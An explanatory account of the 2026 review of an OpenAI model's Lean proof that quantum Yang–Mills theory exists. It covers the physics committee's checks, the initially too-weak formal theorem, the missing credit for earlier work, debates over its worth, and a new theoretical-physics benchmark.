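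Withholding the proof might have been easier to defend if OpenAI had not announced the result. A cautious reviewer holds back an unchecked proof so that people don't rely on a result that may be wrong. But OpenAI had already said publicly that the result was right, so withholding the proof could not keep anyone from believing it and only prevented them from testing it.

In a well-known precedent, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and a small number of referees checked the manuscript in private. One of them, Nick Katz, found a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor did not repair until September 1994. During those months other mathematicians pressed Wiles to release the manuscript, much as AGMAI pressed for the Yang–Mills proof. The case shows that a few good referees can catch a serious error in private. But Wiles had explained his strategy in public lectures,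 and he needed time to repair his own argument, a reason the five physicists did not have.

The committee compared its hold to the one on the arXiv, the server where physicists post their papers, whose moderators hold submissions for a few days. It admitted that its own questions were harder and needed more time. The two holds differ more than that suggests, because arXiv moderators screen papers and do not verify proofs. Their delay is also short and familiar. On 26 October nobody had said how long the Yang–Mills hold would last, and by the second statement eight days had passed. The committee later recommended "a short, fixed period", which is a better policy than the one it started with.

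Equal treatment is a sound principle, but it doesn't settle much here. Other researchers who sent their work to the committee could publish it at any time. OpenAI presumably could have too, but chose to leave the decision to Gross. A policy for everyone who does this would be fair, but in practice it would apply mainly to companies that want someone else to vouch for their results.

The arrangement also made it hard to tell who was responsible for the delay. OpenAI would tell critics that the physicists had decided to wait, and the physicists could reply that they were being careful with a claim they had never asked for. AGMAI had avoided this problem by leaving each company responsible for its own decisions. Gross's committee came to a similar view on 25 November. It wrote that the group applying a delay should not also set the policy, and it stopped delaying releases.

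### Publicity before proof

In its announcement, OpenAI conceded part of the case against its plan, writing that the choice of the first shepherds "creates asymmetry of information". People with early access to a major proof can start on the next problem before anyone else knows the method. In this case, the next problem was the mass gap, which carried a million-dollar prize. No critic produced evidence that a committee member had used the two weeks in this way. But the advantage existed whether or not anyone used it, and AGMAI could not restore the time outsiders had lost by making a request.

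The company also said it did not seek academic credit for its internal models' discoveries. Pearl was suspicious of a plan in which OpenAI hands out discoveries, and the credit for them, to grateful scientists. Taken to extremes, Pearl wrote, the plan could make OpenAI resemble Immortan Joe, the tyrant in the film *Mad Max: Fury Road* who doles out water to his parched subjects. The joke is unfair to the physicists, who were free to refuse. But even without academic credit, OpenAI could still benefit from headlines about a famous problem. The first reports could not include an independent expert's opinion of the proof because nobody outside the circle had read it.

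Christoph Schiller expected this kind of publicity to backfire. On 31 October, his *How to destroy AI credibility with the Yang-Mills millennium problem* (Schiller, 2026) presented the affair as a lesson in lowering an AI company's value with a press release. Schiller is a physicist who writes the free textbook series *Motion Mountain* and a newsletter of the same name with more than 3,000 subscribers. He is also known for a theory, pursued by few other physicists, in which elementary particles are tangles of strands. He is not a specialist in the rigorous construction of quantum fields.

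Schiller's warning about risk was sensible at the time, because OpenAI had staked its reputation on a proof that the public could not see, and a serious error would have been very embarrassing. But the prediction about pure Yang–Mills theory was wrong, since the committee accepted the proof within weeks. The warning holds up better for the claims about QCD and the Standard Model, which the committee's verdict did not cover. It is hard to test whether the press release lowered the company's value, which depends on much more than one theorem.

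The decision to wait annoyed a lot of people, according to 4gravitons, whose post was ready by 4 November. The blogger's own reaction was milder and more about the theorem than the delay. The blogger had not expected AI to solve Yang–Mills next, because someone would also have to convince people that a particular approach "actually did the job", but wrote in the post that this expectation was probably wrong, "though we don't quite know yet".

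## The committee's verdict and the release of the proofs, November 2026

On Monday 9 November 2026 the five physicists announced that they would publish the proof, and on Tuesday they put it in a public GitHub repository. The announcement was probably their third statement, since the second came out on 3 November and the fourth on 25 November. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) reports that a piece was still missing. This was most likely the 1,147 pages of ordinary mathematical text, which Lausson had said would follow the Lean code. The committee published its assessment, also on Tuesday. According to Antipov, it was positive about the mathematical construction but listed several open questions.

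### How the committee checked the proof

In a news report of 12 November, Antipov writes that the experts examined the wording of the theorem, its dependencies and the working of the code, in addition to the result from Lean. The code was easy to check, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can run Lean's kernel over the files and see whether it accepts them.

Dependencies need more care, because a Lean proof may rely on a result that has been assumed without proof. The kernel then certifies only that the conclusion follows from the assumption. One earlier Lean project in the rigorous theory of quantum fields assumed three textbook theorems in its first release. This is legitimate when the theorems are well known and the authors disclose that they assumed them, but an assumption could also contain the whole difficulty of the problem. Lean has a command that lists every assumption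 a theorem depends on, so a reader can quickly find such an assumption.

Checking the theorem's wording took the most judgement. The committee had to ask whether a physicist would recognise each of the definitions behind it (the lattice, the gauge group, the limits and the axioms).

### The first theorem and the stronger tests

On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the wording of OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak, because a theory could have satisfied it without being Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Their statement does not explain what the first theorem left out or what the new tests require. But the official problem text makes it fairly clear where a formal theorem can fall short, and three invented examples show how easily this happens.

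If a theorem established only that, for some choice of the coupling at each spacing, Wilson's lattice theories converge to a theory with the right symmetries and reflection positivity, an empty theory would satisfy it. Setting 6/g² = 1 at every spacing produces one. At such a strong coupling, the correlation between two plaquettes that face each other r steps apart is roughly (1/18)⁴ʳ, with one factor of 1/18 for each square of the tube that joins them. At ten steps this is about 10⁻⁵⁰. If the spacing halves, the same distance takes twenty steps, and the correlation drops to about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In the limit, different points are completely uncorrelated. The resulting theory would even have a mass gap of a sort, since it has no states above the vacuum.

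Requiring the theory to interact rules this out, but that requirement is hard to word. If the coupling falls to zero much faster than asymptotic freedom prescribes, physicists would expect the limit for SU(3) to be eight fields that do not interact with each other, like eight kinds of light. The usual sign of interaction is that a field's values do not follow Gaussian (bell-curve) statistics. In Yang–Mills theory, however, the observable quantities are gauge-invariant combinations such as the square of the field strength F, and the square of a Gaussian quantity is not Gaussian. For example, if X follows the standard bell curve, then X² − 1 has an average of 0, but its cube has an average of 8, whereas the cube of a Gaussian quantity with average 0 also has an average of 0. A theory without interaction could therefore satisfy a theorem that defined interaction as "not Gaussian".

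The behaviour at short distances is a better test, but a delicate one. Without interaction, the correlation between F² at two points a distance x apart grows like 1/x⁸ as the points approach each other. Asymptotic freedom multiplies this, to leading order, by a factor proportional to 1/ln²(1/xΛ), where Λ is the theory's fixed scale. When xΛ shrinks from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, 1/x⁸ grows by a factor of 10²⁴, while the logarithmic factor, which is the only sign of the interaction, shrinks by a factor of 4. A theorem stating that the correlation grows no faster than 1/x⁸ would therefore be true with or without interaction. Jaffe and Witten ask for agreement with asymptotic freedom at short distances, so a formal theorem that fully meets their standard has to include the logarithm.

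A proof can pass a stronger test than the theorem it was written for, because proofs often establish more than their last line. Someone who shows that a number equals 5, for example, may announce only that it is positive. In Lean, a theorem of the form "there exists a theory with these properties" gives later users only the properties it lists, so to test a further property, the committee had to go back to the construction inside the files. Douglas and colleagues write that the submission passed, which suggests that the construction did not have to change. They do not say who wrote the additional Lean proofs, or how many the tests required.

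The committee wrote its tests after it had seen the proof, so it could have made them too easy without meaning to. This is less of a concern because the standard dates from 2000 and Jaffe, who helped write it, was on the committee. Since 10 November, anyone who thinks the tests are too easy has also been able to write and run harder ones.

OpenAI's mass release in October had contained larger mismatches. On 12 November theHigherGeometer passed on an example from the Xena blog. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader can find that mismatch by comparing the code with the text. The committee needed to know the physics in the Yang–Mills case, because the text and the code could have agreed perfectly and both still have been too weak.

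### What the theorem covers

The committee accepted a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, without quarks, exists in four dimensions. According to Antipov, the construction starts from a lattice and takes the spacing to zero, the step where earlier attempts had run into serious difficulties.

In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues name neither the gauge groups nor the axioms. Antipov reports that, in the committee's opinion, the model solved the first part of the prize problem. If that is accurate, the proof covers every compact simple gauge group and establishes axioms at least as strong as Wightman's or Osterwalder and Schrader's, because Jaffe and Witten require both. A proof for SU(3) alone would cover the gauge group of the strong force but would not solve the first part of the problem. There is no obvious physical reason for the result to hold for one group and fail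 for another. In the one-loop formula for pure Yang–Mills theory, the factor 11 for SU(3) becomes 11N/3 for SU(N), which is positive for every N, so all these theories are asymptotically free.

Antipov writes that the work does not establish that the infinite-volume limit is unique. In an ordinary magnet, for example, it is not. If the atoms at the surface of a box of iron at low temperature are forced to point up, the atoms in the middle mostly point up too, however large the box grows, and if the surface atoms are forced to point down, the middle ones mostly point down. The same microscopic law therefore has two infinite-volume limits, and the direction of the surface atoms determines which one appears.

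Physicists do not expect this in pure Yang–Mills theory, where they think all boxes lead to the same result. But nobody has proved that they do, so there could be several theories, each satisfying all the axioms with exactly one vacuum. The theorem establishes that at least one quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, but it is still an assumption that there is only one for each group.

The mass gap is also an open question, and it is connected to uniqueness. With a gap, the boundary's influence falls exponentially with distance. If it falls by a factor of e over each correlation length, it is down to about 1/22,000 at ten correlation lengths from the wall and about 1/485,000,000 at twenty. A proof that this happens at the same rate in boxes of every size would probably show that the boundary doesn't matter, and so that the limit is unique. That is why Jaffe and Witten had expected control of the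 gap to come first and the infinite-volume limit to follow. OpenAI's model reached infinite volume without proving a gap, which makes the method interesting in itself and explains why a result about existence could leave uniqueness open.

The theorem does not rule out a version of the theory with excitations of arbitrarily low energy. Hardly any physicist believes in such a version, because it would contradict the lattice simulations.

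### A certified proof that nobody fully understood

According to Antipov, who cites a Scientific American article on the verdict, the committee members used OpenAI's model Astra to study the code. They approved the proof but acknowledged that they did not yet fully understand it. Antipov adds that people still have to reconstruct the logic of the solution and find out which new ideas it contains.

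Reading all 1,147 pages in the fifteen days between the announcement and the verdict would have meant reading about 76 pages a day, and a mathematician who reads a difficult paper closely may manage only a few. The committee could still reach a verdict because the kernel had checked every step. Its members had to understand only the theorem and its definitions, which are normally a small part of the whole.

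Mathematicians had already accepted proofs that no person could check by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. A panel of referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and ended up 99 per cent certain that it was correct. Hales then led a project that checked every step by computer. But in both cases people had designed the strategy and could explain it in a lecture, and they used the computer for the parts that were too long to do by hand. With Yang–Mills, a machine devised the strategy as well. The committee could be more certain of the individual steps than Hales's referees were, but it knew less about why the proof works.

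Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, computer scientists at Georgia Tech, object to this way of proceeding. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem comes to count as true through a social process in which people read it, criticise it, generalise it and use it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply this argument to OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts with claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. They call the release industrial pollution because it uses up the limited attention of the people who would have to digest it. They see three fatal weaknesses in automated proof, which they call specification, regress and utility.

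The case is a good test of their view, although they were not writing about Yang–Mills. It supports their concern about specification, the question of whether a formal statement expresses what people meant. OpenAI's first theorem passed a computer check, and only physicists could tell that it was too weak. Their objection about regress, that whatever checks a proof must itself be checked, is weaker. Lean's kernel is small, many people have examined it, and anyone can run the Yang–Mills files again, whereas a human referee's judgement is much harder to repeat.

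DeMillo and Lipton's main thesis describes what happened less well. Five experts came to believe the theorem, with good reason, before anyone had digested its proof. Part of the social process did take place, since people read and criticised the definitions and stated the claim more strictly, but this took far less effort than absorbing the whole argument. DeMillo and Lipton's distinction between posting a result and making it part of shared knowledge holds up better. Even a proof that is certainly correct is of little help to someone who wants to prove the mass gap next if nobody can explain it.

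The committee's use of Astra raises a separate problem, because OpenAI built both Astra and the model that found the proof. The two could share a bias that led the first model to use a questionable definition and Astra to overlook it. This could not affect the kernel's check, but it could affect how the committee understood the definitions. The committee's own formal tests offer some protection. Even if Astra had explained a definition wrongly, a test written in Lean would have applied to the actual definition, provided the physicists understood their own test. A second opinion from another company's model would have been an easy further safeguard, and anyone can now get one because the files are public.

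### Missing credit for earlier work

Douglas and colleagues also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". They do not name the work or its authors, and they do not say whether OpenAI's text failed to cite it or cited it without making clear how much the proof depends on it. Their statement contains no reply from OpenAI.

Tadeusz Balaban's papers of the 1980s are the obvious foundation, but they did not cover gauge-invariant averages or infinite volume. OpenAI's model either found new arguments for those steps or drew on other people's. In 1993 Jacques Magnen, Vincent Rivasseau and Roland Sénéor published a different construction of four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory, also without the infinite-volume limit. Specialists would have to compare the two proofs line by line to determine whether the new one uses any of their work.

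The kernel cannot detect a missing credit, and a Lean proof removes one of the practical reasons for giving it. In an ordinary paper, the argument often depends on its citations. If an author uses a theorem of Balaban's to establish a bound and leaves out the reference, the argument has a gap. A complete Lean proof must also contain the proof of that bound, so it is valid whether or not it names Balaban, and only fairness requires the reference. A model that has learned a method from the literature can therefore produce a correct formal proof that does not show where the method came from.

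The fault therefore does not weaken the theorem, but it distorts the picture of what the AI achieved. The model may have mostly followed Balaban, completing a programme he had designed and carried a long way, or it may have mainly used its own ideas, which would be a different kind of achievement. Outsiders need a proper account of the sources to tell which is closer to the truth. OpenAI had said that it did not seek academic credit for what its internal models discovered, so the credit can go to others, but someone still has to identify them in writing.

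The committee made its criticism less useful by leaving out the names. A general remark that earlier work deserves more credit does little for the people who did that work, and OpenAI cannot easily correct an omission that nobody has publicly specified. The committee plans to keep reviewing whether claimed proofs attribute ideas fairly and to recruit more experts for this.

### The fourth statement and the end of withholding

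In its statement of 25 November, the committee defended its decision to hold back the proof but gave up the practice. It argued that the weak theorem and the missing credit showed the value of checking material before release. It said that material a company leaves to such a group should be held for a short, fixed period, so that readers receive it with an account of what it does and does not establish.

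The committee's experience shows how hard it would be to set the length of that period. Five experts needed about two weeks after the announcement to check one theorem, on pure Yang–Mills theory. A hold of a few days, like the one on the arXiv, would have ended before they finished. The claims about QCD and the Standard Model were still unassessed a month after the announcement, so a period long enough to cover them would no longer be short. A fixed limit would still help outsiders, who would know when the wait ends even if the assessment has to follow later.

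The committee did not think that the group applying a delay should also set the policy on delays. It wanted physicists to decide the policy in an open discussion, preferably organised by a professional society, and promised not to delay any release before then. That day it published all the remaining OpenAI material it had, in the form it had received it, and undertook to do the same with anything that arrived later. It marked each item as unassessed and noted the problems it already knew of.

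Releasing files with a list of known problems is a sensible compromise. Outsiders can start work at once and still get the warnings that a check before publication is supposed to provide. The committee had promised a full day's notice in its second statement, but in its fourth it announced a release for the same day. Unless it had given notice separately, it broke that minor promise.

Unlike the committee, a professional society could consult thousands of physicists and set rules that did not depend on whom a company approached. Mathematicians already had the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, and physicists had no equivalent. But a society's rules would bind only those who agreed to follow them, so OpenAI or any competitor could still post a proof on its own website without asking anyone. A policy would matter most to physicists deciding whether to accept an invitation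 like the one Gross received, since they could point to agreed terms and refuse anything else.

The committee had meanwhile also agreed to review submissions from other researchers. It could not promise to look at all of them, but said it would publish its assessment of each one it reviewed. It did not name the researchers, so it is unclear whether Sussman and Alpöge's experiment was among the submissions. The committee also planned meetings to help people understand the results, first for an extended group and eventually for the wider community.

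The word "unassessed" soon caused some confusion. It applied to the rest of the published material, not to the Yang–Mills proof, which the committee had already checked and reported on. On 7 December the headline of *Un théorème « un peu trop faible » au départ* (Lausson, 2026) said that OpenAI believed it had proved Yang–Mills but that the physicists were publishing everything as "unassessed". A reader who saw only the headline could conclude that nobody had yet judged the Yang–Mills proof. The headline correctly says that the first theorem was too weak, but omits that the proof then passed the stronger tests.

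### QCD and the Standard Model

The rest included OpenAI's larger claims, for QCD and for a completion of the Standard Model. The committee's acceptance of the first proof lends these claims some support, since it shows that the model can produce a serious construction of a quantum field theory. There is also reason for caution, because OpenAI's first formal theorem did not quite match the announcement even in the simplest case, and theories with more kinds of particle require more definitions, any of which could be wrong.

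QCD is an easy example. The heavier a quark is, the less it affects processes at ordinary energies, and in the limit of infinite mass it has no effect. Suppose someone formally proved that the lattice theory with quarks has a continuum limit for some choice of the quark masses, but the theorem allowed these masses to grow without bound as the lattice spacing shrinks. The limit could then be pure Yang–Mills theory, which has no quarks, even though quarks appear in the theorem and the code. A proper theorem has to keep the physical masses finite and show that the quarks are still there in the limit. An assessment would have to establish whether OpenAI's theorem does this.

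Criticism of the Standard Model claim came within hours. Late in the evening of 25 November (universal time), theHigherGeometer quoted the critic who called OpenAI's description of it fraudulent because the construction has no Higgs field. After looking through the new files, this critic was even more convinced that the whole affair was a "publicity stunt". The speed of the reaction doesn't weaken the point about the Higgs field, because seeing which fields a construction contains takes much less time than checking a long proof. But "publicity stunt" is too harsh a judgement on the whole affair, since the proof for pure Yang–Mills theory had passed its tests two weeks earlier.

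The critic also mentioned in passing that it is hard to work out the properties of the SU(5) construction, a difficulty that may matter more in the long run. One can prove that a theory exists without determining which particles it contains or how heavy they are. Physicists know what to expect from pure Yang–Mills theory because they have decades of simulations. They have far less guidance for a chiral theory such as this one, since chiral theories are so difficult to put on a lattice.

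On 15 November, between the two releases, OpenAI published *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, a guest post on that difficulty by Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at Santa Barbara and a visiting scientist at OpenAI. The post is separate from the committee's material, though easy to mistake for part of it. Craig, who belongs to the same institute as Gross, had worked out a candidate for a lattice version of the Standard Model and a detailed proof to go with it, with help from GPT-6 Astra.

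The main obstacle is the phase, or angle, of a complex number. On a lattice, one gets this number by summing over all the possible behaviours of a left-handed particle in a given gauge field. Its size is well understood, but its angle is ambiguous, and one has to choose the angle for every gauge field at once, so that it varies smoothly and respects gauge symmetry. Success would give the Standard Model a finite starting point like the one Wilson gave Yang–Mills theory in 1974, but would not prove that the Standard Model has a continuum limit. In its October announcement, OpenAI had claimed a larger theory that completes the Standard Model, whereas Craig's post is about the Standard Model itself and describes the result as a candidate and a step.

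## What commentators said the theorem is worth, November 2026

The committee's acceptance of OpenAI's proof did not change any number that physicists calculate. Simulations of pure Yang–Mills theory had already put the mass of the lightest glueball, a particle made only of gluons, at about 1.7 GeV, a little less than twice the mass of a proton. The theorem does not establish that this mass is above zero. Commentators therefore disagreed about whether the result matters to physics at all, and some thought OpenAI had claimed too much for it.

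### The case for a shrug

In *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), which the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished from the popular-science magazine Fanpu, Ren Pingsheng explains why physicists stayed calm. Experiments at particle accelerators had confirmed Yang–Mills theory decades earlier, so only mathematicians still needed a proof. Ren compares the theory to a bridge that has carried traffic for decades without an accident, although nobody could produce the full structural calculations. A physicist on the social network X, whom Ren does not name, was ruder and described the result as finishing a job for extremely mathematical people.

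This is right about predictions, but accelerators have tested less than Ren implies. They test theories that include quarks. Nature contains no pure Yang–Mills theory, so the evidence for its glueballs comes from simulations. No accelerator could show that the continuum limit exists either, because a lattice with a fine enough spacing would produce the same collisions. As Kagan-Kans wrote in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026), experiment ties physics to the real world in a way that has no counterpart in mathematics. A physicist can be satisfied with a theory that works at every distance anyone can measure, but the theorem is about distances too small to measure.

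A different theorem could have helped with the simulations. Physicists run them at several spacings and extrapolate to zero, usually assuming that the error shrinks with the square of the spacing. If a simulation gives a mass of 1.60 at one spacing and 1.69 at half that spacing, the remaining error should be a third of the difference, giving an estimate of 1.72. A proof with an explicit bound on the error would turn that assumption into a theorem. The committee has not claimed such a bound for OpenAI's proof, and the constants in proofs of this kind are usually far too large to be useful in practice.

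### Why rigour may matter more than it did

The blogger at 4gravitons agrees that nobody doubted Yang–Mills theory in the everyday sense, but thinks that physicists who are unimpressed by the proof rely on outdated intuitions. In the blogger's view, physicists knew that good axioms let people prove further things but mostly ignored this, because they had moved on by the time mathematicians had carefully proved a result. The blogger has seen a few people notice that "math is no longer slow".

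The blogger attributes the change to the way companies train their models. A model learns a skill by working through a huge number of examples. In most subjects people have to grade the answers, but Lean checks proofs automatically, so once someone has expressed a part of physics in Lean, a model can practise on it without human graders. OpenAI's files provide some of what this requires, since anyone can now use the definitions in them to state a new claim about Yang–Mills theory and set a model to prove it. That would be useful even if nobody read the original proof. But a model also needs many problems, from easy to hard, and one proof, however long, covers a narrow range, though its intermediate results could serve as exercises.

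The blogger gives no example of the controversial corner case in which sceptics would want a proof, but the dispute over asymptotic freedom is a plausible one. From the 1990s the physicists Adrian Patrascioiu and Erhard Seiler argued that asymptotic freedom, which physicists derive from an expansion in powers of the coupling, might fail in the full theory. Most of their colleagues found the simulation evidence against this convincing, but a simulation never reaches zero lattice spacing and so could not refute them outright. If the committee's stronger tests include the short-distance behaviour that Jaffe and Witten asked for, OpenAI's proof establishes that an asymptotically free theory exists. Patrascioiu and Seiler also suspected that the lattice theory loses its mass gap once the coupling is weak enough, and the theorem leaves that open.

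The boldest part of the blogger's argument is about quantum gravity. Any theory of it will eventually need experiments, but the blogger points out that many current disputes are mathematical. String theorists believe that a single theory unites the different versions of string theory, and their critics do not. Researchers in loop quantum gravity think that their theory can describe a world like ours, while others think that the space and time it produces are too crumpled to resemble ours. Researchers in a third approach, asymptotic safety, collect evidence that gravity stays well behaved at short distances, but sceptics find the evidence too weak. If one of these theories had axioms, a proof might settle such a dispute, and a good enough AI might find it.

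Yang–Mills theory already had a lattice version, axioms, Balaban's estimates and a written standard of success. 虎嗅网 gives a similar list to explain why AI could solve this problem. For contrast, it quotes Daniel Harlow, who works on quantum gravity at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and whose point is that nobody can hand over a Lean certificate stating that something is the theory of quantum gravity. The 4gravitons blogger had taken nearly the same view in an earlier post, writing that quantum gravity was a matter of which unwelcome consequences one is willing to accept, not of technical skill. The two posts are compatible if proofs settle only conditional questions. For example, a theorem could show that a particular version of loop quantum gravity never produces smooth space, but its supporters could answer that the mathematician had formalised the wrong version.

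The blogger also doubts that companies will pursue such questions. AI work in physics and mathematics looked to the blogger like a mixture of advertising, benchmarking and employees' hobbies, which makes it hard to predict what anyone will attempt next. If long-standing physics questions are expensive and bring little publicity, companies may leave them alone. Some physics is already cheap. By the blogger's account, Anthropic spent roughly $1,000 on a significant calculation in the blogger's old field, compared with $15 million for a famous problem in mathematics. (Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, paid the blogger to write about that calculation. The blogger disclosed this, and the argument about Yang–Mills is in any case favourable to the value of OpenAI's result.)

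### Existence as a social problem

AI had already solved hard problems, but the blogger doubted that it would solve Yang–Mills next because people might not accept any one approach. In the post, published on 6 November, four days before the committee's verdict, the blogger guessed that the theorem probably held up but warned that "there could well be a loophole that wasn't considered".

Douglas and colleagues found a loophole of this kind in the wording of the first formal theorem. After the proof passed their stronger tests, five physicists with different backgrounds agreed, about two weeks after the announcement, that it established the theory's existence. That is much faster than one would expect if each expert had their own standard of existence. They shared the standard in the official problem text, and because Lean had checked the individual steps, they didn't have to argue about those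 first, as they normally would.

The blogger's expectation still had some support. The five members could agree without speaking for the whole field, and OpenAI had approached their chairman. Within weeks someone was arguing that a proof of this kind did not count as a solution, the sort of disagreement the blogger had in mind.

### The charge that OpenAI oversold the result

According to an article on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, critics said OpenAI was exaggerating when it presented the result as half of a Millennium problem, because the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes "weak existence" proofs like this one.

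The article does not name the critics. One likely source is Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a long-standing critic of string theory. On 11 November, the day after the committee released the Lean code, Woit called the affair a publicity stunt. Two weeks later, theHigherGeometer quoted an unnamed critic who used the same phrase and claimed to be more convinced of it than ever. The Chinese article also mentions critics who became surer, after reading the new files, that the affair was a publicity show. Given the shared wording, Woit is probably the person theHigherGeometer quoted. The wording is weaker evidence that he also made the point about weak existence.

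Weak existence is a technical term. On a finite lattice, the averages of many observable quantities stay within fixed bounds, however fine the grid and however large the box. A bounded list of numbers need not approach a single value, as 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on shows, but it always contains an endless part that does, such as every second entry here. Mathematicians can repeat this selection for one quantity after another until they have a sequence of lattices on which all the averages converge. Jaffe and Witten do not accept this compactness argument by itself, because it establishes very little about the limit. Reflection positivity survives, because numbers that are never negative cannot have a negative limit. But positive numbers can shrink to zero, so an interaction may vanish in the limit. Symmetry under all rotations also needs a separate proof, since a square grid looks the same only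 after quarter turns.

The charge as the Chinese article reports it omits Jaffe and Witten's exception for authors who also establish properties of the limit, such as the axioms and the mass gap, by other techniques. OpenAI's proof may well use compactness somewhere, because that would explain why it does not show that the infinite-volume limit is unique. But the committee tested whether the limit was Yang–Mills theory, which is a property of the limit, and Jaffe, who co-wrote the exclusion, was one of the five who accepted the result. If the proof also establishes the axioms, the exception seems to cover it. A strict reader could still insist on the mass gap, but then nobody could use compactness to solve the existence half of the problem without also proving the mass gap.

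Calling the theorem "half" of the problem is imprecise, since the Clay Institute offers no half prize and nobody knows how the difficulty divides between existence and the mass gap. 4gravitons more modestly calls existence "just the first step".

The charge of exaggeration is stronger against the October announcement. At the end of November there was still no independent verdict on the claims about QCD and the Standard Model in OpenAI's heading, and the committee had accepted only what KITP called a subproblem. The claims may turn out to be correct, but OpenAI had advertised them before anyone outside could check them, the practice Schiller had criticised in October.

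### The mass gap

The blogger 4gravitons thinks the first test of whether AI can do anything useful with the new foundations is the rest of the prize problem, proving the mass gap: "If it can't do that, it probably can't do much else." Nobody seriously doubts that the gap exists, so the blogger is mainly interested in what a method strong enough to prove it could prove next.

In 2021 the mathematician Sourav Chatterjee proved that, on a lattice, a sufficiently strong form of the mass gap together with a certain symmetry implies confinement, the fact that quarks never appear alone. A proof of the gap in that form may therefore also explain confinement.

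OpenAI's theorem provides a definite continuum theory for the statement that the gap is above zero to refer to. Before November, no such theory had been proven to exist. But the theorem doesn't provide a method for handling the range of distances where the gap arises. In the one-loop formula for SU(3), with distance in place of the lattice spacing, g² is about 1 at a thousandth of the length 1/Λ, about 3 at a tenth of it, and about 10 at half of it, where an expansion in powers of g² is useless.

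Mathematicians have tools for strong coupling. In 1978 Konrad Osterwalder and Seiler proved that the lattice theory has a gap when the coupling is strong enough, but only at a fixed lattice spacing. A natural plan is to start on a very fine lattice, where the coupling is weak, average over larger and larger blocks as Balaban did, and switch to the strong-coupling methods once the coupling has grown. But some intermediate couplings are too strong for Balaban's estimates and too weak for Osterwalder and Seiler's. A proof of the gap along these lines has to handle those couplings in boxes of every size.

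### Theories with quarks

Antipov introduces Yang–Mills theory by noting that most of the mass of the human body comes from the energy of moving and interacting particles. The masses of the quarks in a proton account for about 9 of its 938 MeV, or one per cent. This is a good reason to care about the strong force, but it is a fact about QCD. The theory in the accepted theorem has no quarks and therefore no protons.

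The theorem supplies control over the gluons, which any construction of QCD needs. But quarks make the lattice calculation less local, because summing over all their possible behaviours multiplies Wilson's weight by a determinant that depends on the gluon field everywhere at once. A proof has to show that distant parts of the field contribute little to this determinant, which is hardest when the quarks are light.

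Quarks also change what one should try to prove next. In pure Yang–Mills theory, the energy needed to pull apart two fixed test charges grows without limit as the distance grows. With real quarks, as Antipov describes, the field between a quark and an antiquark stretches like a string until it holds enough energy to create a new pair, which leaves two bound particles instead of two free quarks. The usual test for confinement therefore no longer works. The gap also depends on the quark masses. If the two lightest quarks were massless, physicists would expect massless particles called pions, and QCD would have no gap. So the two halves of the prize problem do not carry over to QCD unchanged, even if the committee upholds OpenAI's separate existence claim for it.

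### A proof that people can follow

Jaffe and Douglas, the committee members who had followed the problem longest, gave their views in the joint statements. In the last one, Douglas and colleagues treated understanding the proof as more important than extending it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already discussed the value of AI-generated mathematics in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), writing about OpenAI's 372 October papers rather than Yang–Mills. He knew of no direct practical use for any of those results. But he had no doubt that if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in all the papers, they would do all sorts of new things with them, some of practical value. The one alternative he allowed for was to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well.

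By this standard, the most valuable part of the Yang–Mills proof is probably its passage to infinite volume, for which Jaffe and Witten had known no method. If the idea behind it is general, people could try it on other field theories. The Lean files contain every step of the argument, but no explanation of which steps are essential to the idea and which are routine. According to 虎嗅网, another team, which was using Anthropic's model Claude on the same problem, admitted that manuscripts of this sort could only be read with AI. Reading with AI may be enough for someone who wants to check a lemma, but it is a poor way for a field to learn a method unless the AI's explanations are good enough for people to teach from.

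A proof can take a long time to understand even when a human wrote it. Balaban finished his main papers on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory in the late 1980s, and few people mastered them. More than twenty years later, the mathematical physicist Jonathan Dimock wrote three long papers explaining Balaban's method, using a much simpler theory with a single self-interacting field in three dimensions.

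## What physicists said about their own work, mid-November to early December

On 17 November, a week after the committee published the Lean code, Kagan-Kans published interviews with seven physics experts about what AI was doing to their field. *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (Guokr, 2026), which retells the interviews for Chinese readers, names Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin as the physicist who had dismissed the theorem on X as a finishing job for mathematical types and added that no physicist cared. The interviews touched only briefly on Yang–Mills, and the seven sounded much less relaxed about their main subject, AI in physics generally.

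### Fifty unpublished problems

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, spent the spring of 2026 on sabbatical at Google DeepMind. Around that time he gave a leading model a problem he had solved but never published, so it could not have memorised the answer from the internet. The model got the problem wrong but did better than he expected. He and Praneeth Netrapalli of DeepMind then asked physicists in many specialties for problems of the same kind.

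Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 problems for *TheoPhysEval*, on topics from fluid flow to black holes. A leading expert without AI could typically solve one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. Some contributors used a small unpublished result from their notes. More often they altered a calculation from one of their recent papers so that it had a new answer. The team calls these "turn-the-crank" problems, because solving them means using known techniques to extend a known result. It advised contributors to publish anything important themselves, so the set contains nothing like the existence of Yang–Mills theory.

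One problem is to calculate the Page time of a model black hole in four spacetime dimensions. The Page time is roughly when the entropy of the black hole's radiation stops growing. An earlier paper that Raju co-wrote had calculated it in five dimensions. A solver has to find that paper, rewrite its equations for four dimensions, and write a program that can solve them even though they become singular at the end points. This took Raju about a day. Two of the weaker AI agents applied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

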